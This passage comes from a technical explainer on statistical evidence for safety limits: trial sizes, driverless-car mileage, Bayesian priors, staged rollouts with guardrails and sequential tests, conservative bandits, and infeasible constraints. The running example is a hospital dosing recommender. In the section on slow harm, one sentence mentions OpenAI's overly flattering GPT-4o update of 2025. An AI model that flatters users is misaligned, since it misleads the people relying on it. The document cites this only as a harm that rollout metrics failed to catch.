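(1 − d)ⁿ + n × d × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which gives roughly 4.7/d.

| Limit | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
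| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Allowing one bleed raises the number of patients required by almost 60%, from 299 to 473. The hospital has to decide before the trial how many bleeds it will allow. If it instead starts with 299 patients and extends the trial to 473 only if it sees one bleed, a recommender with a true bleed rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

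The hospital could test its 1% limit on 299 patients with no bleeds allowed, but that trial would reject many recommenders that meet the limit. One with a true bleed rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. With 1,950 patients and up to 12 bleeds allowed, the same recommender would pass about 81% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would still pass less than 5% of the time. If the hospital also wanted a limit of 0.01% on fatal bleeds, it would need 29,956 patients without a fatal bleed, three times as many patients as in all its records.

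### Why testing alone can't show ultra-low failure rates

Aviation guidance limits each critical failure to a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To support that limit, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear, on average.

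They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is for testers to fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and handles one input a second, the voting system fails about once in 10⁸ hours. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Ruling out rare joint failures takes as much testing as before. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of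 one program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without a failure,

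P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 good hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of another million.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system normally handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. A dosing recommender is slow enough to qualify, but this doesn't help the hospital. Although software can compute a million doses in an afternoon, the hospital can learn which ones cause bleeds only from patients who receive them.

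### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

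The 275 million miles is a minimum. A car with a death rate 20% below the human one would still average about 2.4 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 9% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing such an improvement, which would take roughly 500 years.

The 11-billion-mile figure comes from a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes as inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection matters little at 11 billion miles, where about 100 deaths would be expected, but it matters more for much safer cars. If the death rate were 80% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give 177 million miles, which is less than they require when no deaths occur. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

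### What the miles driven by 2026 can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, according to Understanding AI. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on similar roads. That is 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles.

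This is strong evidence that the cars have had fewer serious crashes than people would have had in the same places. Outside researchers found a similar reduction in injury crashes overall. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

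The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's rate combines deaths with serious injuries. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that number applies only if nobody dies, and it comes from a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, reaching 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. If the true improvement is nearer 80%, the fleet would need about 580 million miles, which it could reach in about a year and a half.

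Results for a single city can also provide little evidence. Waymo reports no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 on average over that distance. At that rate, they would have none about 15% of the time.

### Starting from partial confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before its trial, from its design or from similar products. A full Bayesian analysis would require them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and they can rarely justify those probabilities. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Of all the probability distributions that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives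 the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the hospital is confident to degree θ that its recommender's bleeding rate is at most ε, a value below the limit d. The most pessimistic distribution places the rate exactly at ε if the belief is right and just above d if it is wrong. After n patients without a bleed,

confidence that the limit is met = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − d)ⁿ ].

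With d = 1%, the hospital would need the following numbers of patients to reach 95% confidence:

| Belief before the trial | Patients needed with no bleed |
|---|---|
| 80% sure that the rate is at most 0.5% | 310 |
| 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.5% | 149 |
| 80% sure that the rate is at most 0.1% | 173 |
| 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.1% | 83 |
| 80% sure that the rate is at most 1% | No number is enough |

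The first figure is higher than the 299 from the ordinary formula, but the two calculations measure different things. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the ordinary formula limits the chance that a system over the limit passes the trial, while the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the system meets the limit, given the trial and the prior belief.

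The last row shows how pessimistic the method can be. If the hospital believes only that the rate is probably at or below the limit, the true rate might be just above or just below 1%. A run of good results would be almost equally likely in either case.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that fairly high prior confidence could make the necessary testing of driverless cars feasible. The engineers then have to justify that confidence, and if it is too high, their final confidence in the car's safety will be too high as well. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development method could justify much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and we have no other information, its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

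A small doubt about whether a limit holds can add more risk than the limit allows. If the hospital is 99% sure that the rate of fatal bleeds is at most 0.01%, but has no limit on the rate if that is wrong, a patient's risk could be as high as 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that claims about software safety can rarely be free of such doubt, and that expert judgement will therefore continue to matter.

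The simple formulas also assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that consecutive failures increase the necessary testing more than scattered ones do. A hospital might see consecutive failures if a faulty batch of blood tests gave the recommender wrong data about every patient that week.

### Building confidence from earlier safe operation

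An aircraft type may make tens of millions of flights over its lifetime but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, rather than in the whole lifetime. If no failure occurs in those months, that record is evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

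Dividing trial operation into stages doesn't alone improve the odds of completing it without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an operator who doubles the total experience at each stage only an even chance of completing each one. The argument for staging is much stronger if the engineers have good reason to think that the software has no serious fault at all.

For example, the hospital may be 90% sure that its software has no bug that could cause a tenfold overdose, but have no idea how often such a bug would cause one. After 1,000 patients without an overdose, the chance that the next 1,000 are also free of overdoses is at least 97%, whatever the bug's frequency. For the next 10,000 it is at least 93%. If none of those 10,000 has an overdose, the chance for the following 10,000 rises to at least 97%.

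This reasoning suits overdoses caused by bugs, but not bleeds, because some patients will bleed at any dose. Driverless cars are also unlikely to be free of faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of the reasoning for these cars, which combines conservative Bayesian inference with staged deployment and predicts safe operation only over a limited future period.

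### When the system changes during the trial

All these calculations assume that the system on trial is the one people will use afterwards. Suppose the hospital retrains its recommender every month and treats 50 patients with each version. After a year, it has treated 600 patients without a bleed, which would support a limit of 0.5% if the recommender had not changed. But only 50 of those patients were treated with the latest version, which supports a limit of 5.8%.

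To use the other 550, the hospital has to make an assumption about the updates, commonly that each one probably improved the system or at least did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that the fault could make the system worse by any amount. The only way they saw to be confident in a fix was to run the system for a long time afterwards.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much old evidence can contribute when a driverless car moves to a new area. In its example, engineers are initially 80% confident that the car meets its target, and 90% confident that the new area is no riskier for it than the old one. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new area, their confidence that the car meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 such scenarios from the old area raises it only to 89.9%, and more old scenarios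 make almost no difference, because the engineers' initial beliefs limit how far old evidence can raise their confidence.

Waymo's 271 million miles also span changes to its cars and the places they drive. Waymo (2026) reports that safety stayed consistent after the company expanded into more complex settings, including airports. This suggests that past changes didn't cause many more crashes of common kinds. It is much weaker evidence about whether the latest change introduced a fault that might kill someone once in 100 million miles.

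### Near-misses as a substitute

The hospital could instead count something that happens more often than the harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 logged patients had a dangerously high blood-test result under its doctors, and 10 of those 1,000 had a fatal bleed. If one in 100 such results leads to a death, a limit of 0.01% on fatal bleeds corresponds to a limit of 1% on dangerous results. The hospital could then support the limit with 299 patients without a dangerous result, instead of 29,956 without a fatal bleed.

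The reduction in trial operation depends on the ratio of deaths to dangerous test results staying the same under the recommender. If one in ten of its dangerous results were fatal, a 1% rate of dangerous results would mean a death rate of 0.1%, ten times the limit. The recommender might also cause fatal bleeds that the blood test doesn't predict. Training it to avoid high test results makes this more of a concern, since it could learn to lower the results without preventing bleeds. The original ratio is also uncertain because it comes from only ten deaths, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

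Waymo's data show that such ratios can change. Among human drivers in its benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes. At the human ratio, about 10 of these would have been serious, but 3 were. Differences in reporting may explain part of the gap, since Waymo counts every alleged injury. Estimating serious harm from the number of injury crashes gave too high a figure here, but it would give too low a figure for a system that had few minor crashes and a larger share of serious ones.

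### When the planned trial is too short

Before choosing a limit, the hospital can find the strictest one its trial could confirm by dividing 3 by the number of patients it expects to treat. With 600 patients, the trial can't confirm a limit below 0.5% even if nobody bleeds, although several bleeds could still reveal a bad recommender. If the hospital keeps a stricter limit, it needs other evidence that the recommender meets it.

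Following existing rules may not provide that evidence. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that a driverless car could meet every US federal safety standard and still drive into a wall. The evidence has to address the particular harm. To prevent tenfold overdoses, for example, the hospital could add a small program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers could check that program far more thoroughly than a neural network, and perhaps even prove that it works. But Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. A proof could show that the software never orders more than 10 mg, but the doctors would still need evidence that 10 mg is safe.

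## How does a staged rollout limit harm while the limit is being tested?

Suppose the hospital's recommender would cause major bleeds in 5% of patients, but nobody knows this yet. If the hospital used it for everyone at once, the rate of major bleeds would be two and a half times the rate under the doctors. In a staged rollout, the hospital would start with a few dozen patients, check their outcomes, and add more only if the results were good enough. A bad recommender could still harm some of them, but the hospital can decide beforehand roughly how many.

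### Stages, guardrails and reversal

A new policy can first run in shadow mode, in which it logs the actions it would have taken while the existing system stays in control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this step before any live use in safety-critical settings. If the policy sets drug doses, shadow mode would reveal a tenfold overdose, but not whether a plausible dose causes bleeding, because the policy's doses aren't given to patients.

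Live exposure then grows in steps. In an example from the ride-hailing company Uber, given by Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, a new app feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Until the last step, an equally large group chosen at random keeps the old version for comparison. Engineers watch guardrail metrics, such as the share of sessions in which the app crashes, and at each point they can expand, hold or reverse the release.

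Every guardrail metric needs a value at which the rollout stops. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of limit. A fixed limit might require that fewer than 1% of requests fail. A comparison limit compares machines that have the change with similar machines that don't, so a busy evening affects both groups and doesn't cause a false alarm. Each check can also have a rule for missing data, which the hospital would need for patients it fails to follow up.

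Meta runs these checks on every code and configuration change. After each expansion, the system waits for a set period, called the bake time, before checking the metrics. If a check fails, most of the company's release systems automatically restore the previous version. The main problem has been false alarms, which lead engineers to ignore or delete checks. Meta let engineers test a proposed limit against 30 days of past data, and it improved the default checks, which most teams never change. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues report no comparable figure for missed faults, and looser checks could also lower the false-positive rate.

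Developers use similar steps for AI products. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes the release of a new conversational assistant. Its developers first replayed requests through the new system while the old one still answered users. They then sent it a small amount of live traffic, with an immediate fallback, and expanded its use by region and language. They kept the old system ready throughout. For AI agents that update themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the stopping criteria before release and assigning each change to a risk tier. The tier determines how many users get the change at first, how long the trial lasts, and who may approve or reverse it.

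### How many patients can go first?

The hospital can work out the size of the first group from two numbers, the highest rate of bleeding it considers plausible and the number of bleeds it will tolerate. Suppose these are 5% and five. Dividing one by the other suggests 100 patients, but with 100 patients the chance of more than five bleeds is 38%. To keep that chance below 5%, the hospital needs the largest n for which

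P(more than 5 bleeds among n patients, at a rate of 5%) ≤ 5%.

The answer is about 52. With 52 patients, the hospital should expect 2.6 bleeds, and the chance of six or more is 4.5%.

This depends heavily on the 5%, which is a guess. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of more than five bleeds among the 52 is 42%. The calculation also covers only one group. If the hospital recruits 52 patients, sees two bleeds and recruits another 52, the total could easily pass five.

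### A budget for the whole rollout

Li, Mao and Bojinov, in *Balance Risk and Reward*, give an algorithm that keeps the total under control across all the stages. It has five steps:

1. Choose a risk budget B, which is the total harm the release may cause, and an accepted chance δ of using it up.
2. Divide δ among the stages. With T equal shares, each stage gets Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). For δ = 5% and five stages, Δ is about 1%.
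3. Describe what is known about the old and new versions as a probability distribution, and update it with the results so far. The updated distribution is called the posterior.
4. Find the largest number of users m for which P(total harm after this stage exceeds B, given the results so far) ≤ Δ.
5. Give the new version to m users, record what happens and return to step 3. If no m meets the condition, nobody gets the new version at this stage.

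In step 3, Li and colleagues assume that outcomes follow a normal distribution. The posterior mean for each version is then

(μ₀/σ₀² + S/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + M/σ²),

where μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance assumed at the start, S is the sum of the outcomes of the M users seen so far, and σ² is the variance between users. With few users, the estimate stays near the starting assumption. With many, it approaches the observed average. Step 4 then becomes a quadratic equation, which a computer solves instantly. The algorithm never gives the new version to more than half the users, since equal groups allow the most precise comparison.

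A simplified version for the hospital counts every bleed and has a budget of five. Suppose the hospital's starting belief is about as strong as if it had already seen one bleed in 20 patients, and it plans five stages with δ = 5%. The first stage can then have 19 patients. This is fewer than 52 because the hospital now allows for rates above 5% and saves most of δ for later stages. The size of the second stage depends on what happens in the first:

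| Bleeds among the first 19 patients | Bleeds left in the budget | Largest second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 | 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

If none of the first 19 patients or the next 35 has a bleed, the third stage can include 66. The rollout speeds up when results are good and nearly stops when they are bad. But one good stage is weak evidence, because a recommender with a 5% bleeding rate would have no bleeds among its first 19 patients 38% of the time.

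A budget that counts every bleed would eventually end even a successful rollout. A recommender with a bleed rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the doctors' rate, would still cause five bleeds in about 1,000 patients. Li and colleagues therefore count only the harm beyond what the old version would have caused the same people. Each patient gets only one version, so the algorithm has to estimate this extra harm from the comparison group.

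Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 simulated releases per scenario, each with ten stages, 500 users per stage and δ = 5%. When the effect of the new version stayed constant, between 1.2% and 1.5% of the releases used up their budget, even if the outcomes were not normally distributed. When the effect worsened at every stage, 18.28% did. The algorithm chooses the next stage from the results of earlier ones, so it expands the release too fast if the harm is growing.

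Another test used summary statistics from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, with simulated users because the individual data were private. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without a budget, but it roughly matched what the algorithm would do with a particular budget and δ = 1%. A company could use the method this way to find out how much risk it accepts with its usual release schedules.

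Zhao and colleagues compared a similar risk-based rule with fixed schedules. They took data from a harmless Uber release, added an artificial fault averaging 5%, and repeated the test 200 times. They used the same monitoring with every method. The risk-based rule was meant to keep the chance of exceeding a set loss at or below 10%.

| Method | Runs over the set loss | Average time to detect the fault | Average time to release a harmless feature |
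|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, slow | 12% | 58 hours | 67 hours |
| Fixed schedule, fast | 22% | 52 hours | 63 hours |
| Risk-based | 12% | 44 hours | 52 hours |

The risk-based rule was as safe as the slow schedule and faster than both schedules. With 200 runs, 12% is consistent with the 10% target. Zhao and colleagues still advise companies to start with a fixed schedule, which is easier to understand and safe enough for most business uses.

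### Checking the results every day

A hospital watching for bleeds will want to check the results constantly, but each check adds to the chance of an error, as each monthly test of a new policy does. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on a single check has about a 19% chance of at least one over ten evenly spaced checks. Feng and Zhao, data scientists at Uber, found that continuous monitoring with a t-test gave false alarms in 50% of cases.

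Repeated looks can also give false reassurance, so that the hospital expands a bad rollout after one lucky week.

A sequential test avoids both errors. Suppose the hospital wants an alarm if the bleeding rate is above its limit of 1%, and is especially concerned about rates near 3%. It starts with a score of 1. For each patient who bleeds, it multiplies the score by 3%/1%, or 3. For each patient who doesn't, it multiplies by 97%/99%, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

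0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1,

so the score doesn't tend to grow. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how often the hospital looks. The hospital can stop the rollout as soon as the score reaches 20. This would happen if the third bleed came within the first 17 patients, the fourth within 72 or the fifth within 127.

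To show that the recommender meets the limit, the hospital can run the test the other way, comparing a bleed rate of 0.5% with 1%. If no patients bled, the test would need 595 patients, compared with 299 in a trial that checks the results only once, at the end. Each bleed would add about 140 patients. If the true rate is 0.5%, the test would take about 1,900 patients on average. This is close to the 1,950 in the fixed trial that allowed up to 12 bleeds, but the hospital could check the results after every patient.

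Uber uses a version of this test that averages over many possible sizes of effect. It produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true difference with probability 1 − δ:

observed difference ± √( V(V + τ)/τ × [ 2 ln(1/δ) + ln((V + τ)/V) ] ).

Here V is the variance of the observed difference, and τ sets the effect size the test is most sensitive to. At δ = 5%, the interval is at least 50% wider than an ordinary one, so the engineers need more data to detect the same fault.

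Uber's sequential test originally gave false alarms in just over 30% of cases because it assumed that sessions were independent, when many came from the same user. Uber's engineers then divided users at random into groups and estimated the variance by leaving out one group at a time, which brought the rate down to 5%. The hospital would face the same problem if several of its patients shared a ward.

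Netflix made a similar change. Its canary testing, which tries software on a few users first, relied on statistical tests meant for a single use, and this led the company to invest in sequential tests, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides such tests for counts of errors and failures. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that adjusting for each device's performance before the trial lets a canary test finish sooner.

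Feng and Zhao describe how Uber released a phone-number login feature in one city first. The share of sessions with a trip fell, and engineers discovered that many users couldn't log in. They found the fault before the feature reached the rest of the country.

### Staying above a floor

Another way to limit harm is to keep using the baseline policy most of the time and try the new one only when past performance leaves room for a bad result. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to test new strategies while keeping its revenue above a baseline at all times. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the result of the action it chose. A common form of the condition is

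r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × (b₁ + … + bₜ) at every time t,

where r is the learner's expected reward, b is what the baseline would have earned, and α is the fraction that the learner may lose.

Suppose the warehouse's robots deliver 100 parcels a day under the baseline policy and α is 5%. Each day on the baseline adds a credit of 5 parcels. If the new policy might deliver nothing, the warehouse must run the baseline for 19 days before it can try the new policy for one. If the engineers are confident that the new policy would deliver at least 80 parcels, three baseline days are enough. Once they are confident that it would deliver at least 95, they can run it every day.

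Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, apply the idea to systems that show a user two options and learn which one the user prefers. They required the learner's cumulative score to stay above 95% of the baseline's. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, a standard learner's average score fell to 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed below the 95% floor for about the first 100 rounds. Their conservative learner's average never fell below 99.1%. Its total shortfall from the best possible choices was 1.39 times the standard learner's, while always using the baseline gave a shortfall 3.5 times the conservative learner's. The score counts only the better of the two options, so a user may still see one very poor option. That may be acceptable for search results, but not for drug doses, because a patient gets only one dose and it could be the poor option.

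The baseline's own performance may also be uncertain. A cautious comparison, using a low estimate for the new policy and a high one for the baseline, can count the same error twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) instead bounds the difference between the two policies directly, which made the learner fall back on the baseline much less often in experiments. For tasks with several decisions in sequence, *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses capped importance weights to compute a lower bound for each policy from all earlier episodes. If the sum of the bounds is below the floor, the learner uses the baseline for the next episode.

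Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a stricter rule, under which their algorithm switches to a new policy only when the lower bound on its reward is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's reward. In simulated search tasks where clicks were almost random, the algorithm never changed policy for two of the three document collections, although less cautious methods found improvements there. On the third, a less cautious method fell below the baseline, but the algorithm did not. A version without confidence bounds was also safe in every test and usually improved faster, so the experiments don't show that the bounds were necessary. The proof limits the chance of a bad switch at any one time to 10%, but the algorithm checks every round, so the chance of at least one bad switch could be higher.

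A floor on the cumulative total can allow a lot of harm in a short period. After 1,000 days on the baseline, the warehouse has a credit of 5,000 parcels, enough for 52 days with no deliveries. If the hospital limited bleeds in the same way, a long safe period could make room for a sudden cluster of them. To prevent this, the hospital would need a separate limit for each stage or each month.

### Slow harm

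All these methods use the results of one stage to decide on the next, so they work poorly when harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose bleeds can occur up to four weeks after the first dose. The hospital starts treating 50 patients in the first week and doubles the number of new patients every week. By the time it has complete results for the first 50, it has started treating 750. At a bleeding rate of 5%, about 38 of them will bleed, even if the hospital stops immediately.

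The hospital can wait four weeks between stages, which adds up to months, or it can count every patient whose result is still unknown as being at risk. If its budget allows 52 patients and 30 are still in their first four weeks, it can add only 22. Statistical methods can help somewhat, though none can detect a bleed that hasn't happened yet. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) mentions a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a deployed model's risk when outcomes arrive late.

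Meta has the same problem on a shorter timescale. KL and colleagues report that some faults show up only after hours of traffic, while other releases wait in the queue. Waiting longer won't help if no guardrail metric measures the harm, as was the case with OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

### Users who affect one another

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the new policy only if the policy doesn't affect that group. Li and colleagues explicitly assume this. The assumption can easily fail in a warehouse, where robots with a faster new policy might block the aisles and make robots on the old policy collide more often too. If the collision rate rises from 2% to 3% in both groups, the comparison shows no difference.

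A fixed limit of 2.5% would catch this rise, although a comparison limit is usually better when conditions vary from day to day. Using both gives some protection against each problem. Meta also checks other services that a change is likely to affect, using past correlations to identify them. Another remedy is switching whole warehouses or hospitals and comparing them with others. This keeps most of the interaction inside each group, but ten hospitals provide only ten units to compare, however many patients they treat.

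### Early users who differ from later ones

The first users may not be typical of all users. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still fail when a company releases it in every city.

Even a random first group can miss a small population at risk. Suppose the recommender is dangerous for patients with a kidney condition that affects 1 in 200. There is a 77% chance that none of the first 52 patients has it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the hospital would need about 600 patients, and a single patient might not bleed even though the recommender is dangerous for them. The hospital could instead include some of these patients on purpose, under close supervision, and look at their results separately.

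A fault at Cloudflare in January 2026 shows how far a release can get before a company notices such a problem. The company runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Neuteboom, in *What came first*, explains that engineers changed the code to save memory, and in some answers this moved the records stating that one name is an alias for another, so that they sometimes came after the address instead of before it. Most software could read the records in either order, but a common Linux component treated the reordered answer as empty, and three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly.

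The change had been in Cloudflare's test environment for four weeks, but no test checked the order of the records. The global release began at 23:48 on 7 January and reached 90% of servers at 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident 39 minutes later, began to reverse the release at 18:27 and finished at 19:55. Cloudflare's *Global Issues with 1.1.1.1 public resolver* (2026), the status notice from that day, confirms the cause and the reversal.

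Neuteboom doesn't say when the first lookups failed, which metrics the company was watching, or whether the early servers had fewer vulnerable users. The failures may have begun early and gone unnoticed. Whether or not they did, an average over all users is a poor guardrail when a fault affects only some of them severely. Separate failure rates for each type of client software would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

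Conditions can also change during the rollout. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that when developers retrain a model because its data have shifted, they compare the old and new versions while the data are still shifting, and the shift may have corrupted the new version too. The result of the comparison may therefore reverse within a week.

### Harm that can't be undone

Withdrawing the hospital's recommender does not undo the harm to patients who have already bled, whereas Uber can let its users log in again by switching off a faulty login feature. A hospital that sets a risk budget of five bleeds has therefore decided that testing the recommender is worth up to five injuries, and someone has to justify that decision to the patients before the first stage.

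For some harms, even one event is too many. If the recommender might cause a fatal bleed in 1% of patients, and the hospital wants at most a 5% chance of any death, it can expose only five people. The hospital would learn very little if all five survived, since that would happen about a third of the time even with a recommender that killed one patient in five. Smaller stages can't solve this. The hospital would first need other evidence that the fatal rate is far below 1%, or a separate safeguard such as the fixed maximum dose.

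## What happens when a limit is too tight to meet?

A staged rollout can show that the hospital's recommender breaks its limit, but not whether another recommender could have met it. When a limit is impossible to meet, standard training methods produce a system that earns almost none of the reward, and a limit that can only just be met can have much the same effect.

### The margin above the floor

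The Slater margin is the distance between a limit and the floor, the lowest average cost that any available policy can reach:

margin = d − floor.

If the hospital's floor is 0.5%, a limit of 1% has a margin of 0.5 percentage points, and a limit of 0.6% has a margin of 0.1 points.

A feasible limit with a small margin can take far more data to meet. The hospital can only estimate bleeding rates, so it has to aim below the limit by some amount Δ. One way is to start with the best policy at the limit and switch a random share of patients to the policy with the lowest bleeding rate. The necessary share is

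share = Δ / margin.

With a margin of 0.5 points and a Δ of 0.05 points, the hospital switches a tenth of its patients and gives up a tenth of the difference in reward between the two policies. With a margin of 0.1 points and the same Δ, it would have to switch half its patients. To keep the share at a tenth, the hospital has to cut Δ to 0.01 points by estimating bleeding rates five times as precisely. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so this takes about 25 times as many patients.

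The factor here is closer to 15, because a rarer event varies less. It takes about 150,000 patients to measure a 1% bleeding rate to within 0.05 percentage points, and about 2.3 million to measure a 0.6% rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, prove a general version of this result. The number of samples grows as

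1 / (reward loss × margin)²,

where the reward loss is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. If the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount, the margin drops out of the formula. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) finds the same growth when later costs count for less, and proves that no algorithm can avoid it.

Both papers assume that the learner can try any action in any state on demand, as in a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds that the data needed still grow with the inverse square of the margin when the system learns from its own operation instead. The algorithm Wei and colleagues use also needs a lower estimate of the margin, which the hospital doesn't have.

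### Why training gives up on the reward

Lagrangian training looks for the policy that maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round it updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. At a feasible limit, λ can settle at a value where the cost stays at or below d. At an infeasible limit, the average cost is always above d, so λ rises after every round and never settles.

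Suppose the floor is 15, the limit is 10, η is 0.035 and λ starts at 1. The cost exceeds the limit by at least 5, so λ rises by at least 0.175 per round. The reward's share of the total weight, 1/(1 + λ), starts at 50% and falls to at most 5% after 100 rounds and at most 0.6% after 1,000. By then the system is minimising cost almost exclusively, but it still exceeds the limit.

If the hospital set an infeasible limit of 0.1%, its recommender would learn to stop prescribing the blood thinner, and patients would still bleed at five times the limit.

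The multiplier can also become large when the limit is feasible but close to the floor. If the system may choose between policies at random, λ settles no higher than

(reward at the limit − reward of the lowest-cost policy) / margin.

In the hospital's invented trade-off table, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.5% causes 2.8 extra clots for each bleed prevented. If 0.5% is the floor, the multiplier at the 1% limit is at most 2.8. At a limit of 0.6% it could reach about 12, depending on the shape of the curve between 1% and 0.5%. A hospital that moved its limit from 1% to 0.6% could therefore be accepting, at the margin, about 12 extra clots to prevent one bleed, even though no one chose that rate.

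A rising multiplier λ doesn't prove that a limit is impossible to meet, because λ also rises while a policy temporarily breaks a feasible limit. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a model under several fairness requirements. After its accuracy had settled, most of the requirements each failed in 30% to 45% of the training rounds shown, and at least one failed in 85% of them. All the requirements held in the other 15%, so they were feasible together. An engineer who stopped training at an arbitrary round would probably have got a model that broke at least one requirement.

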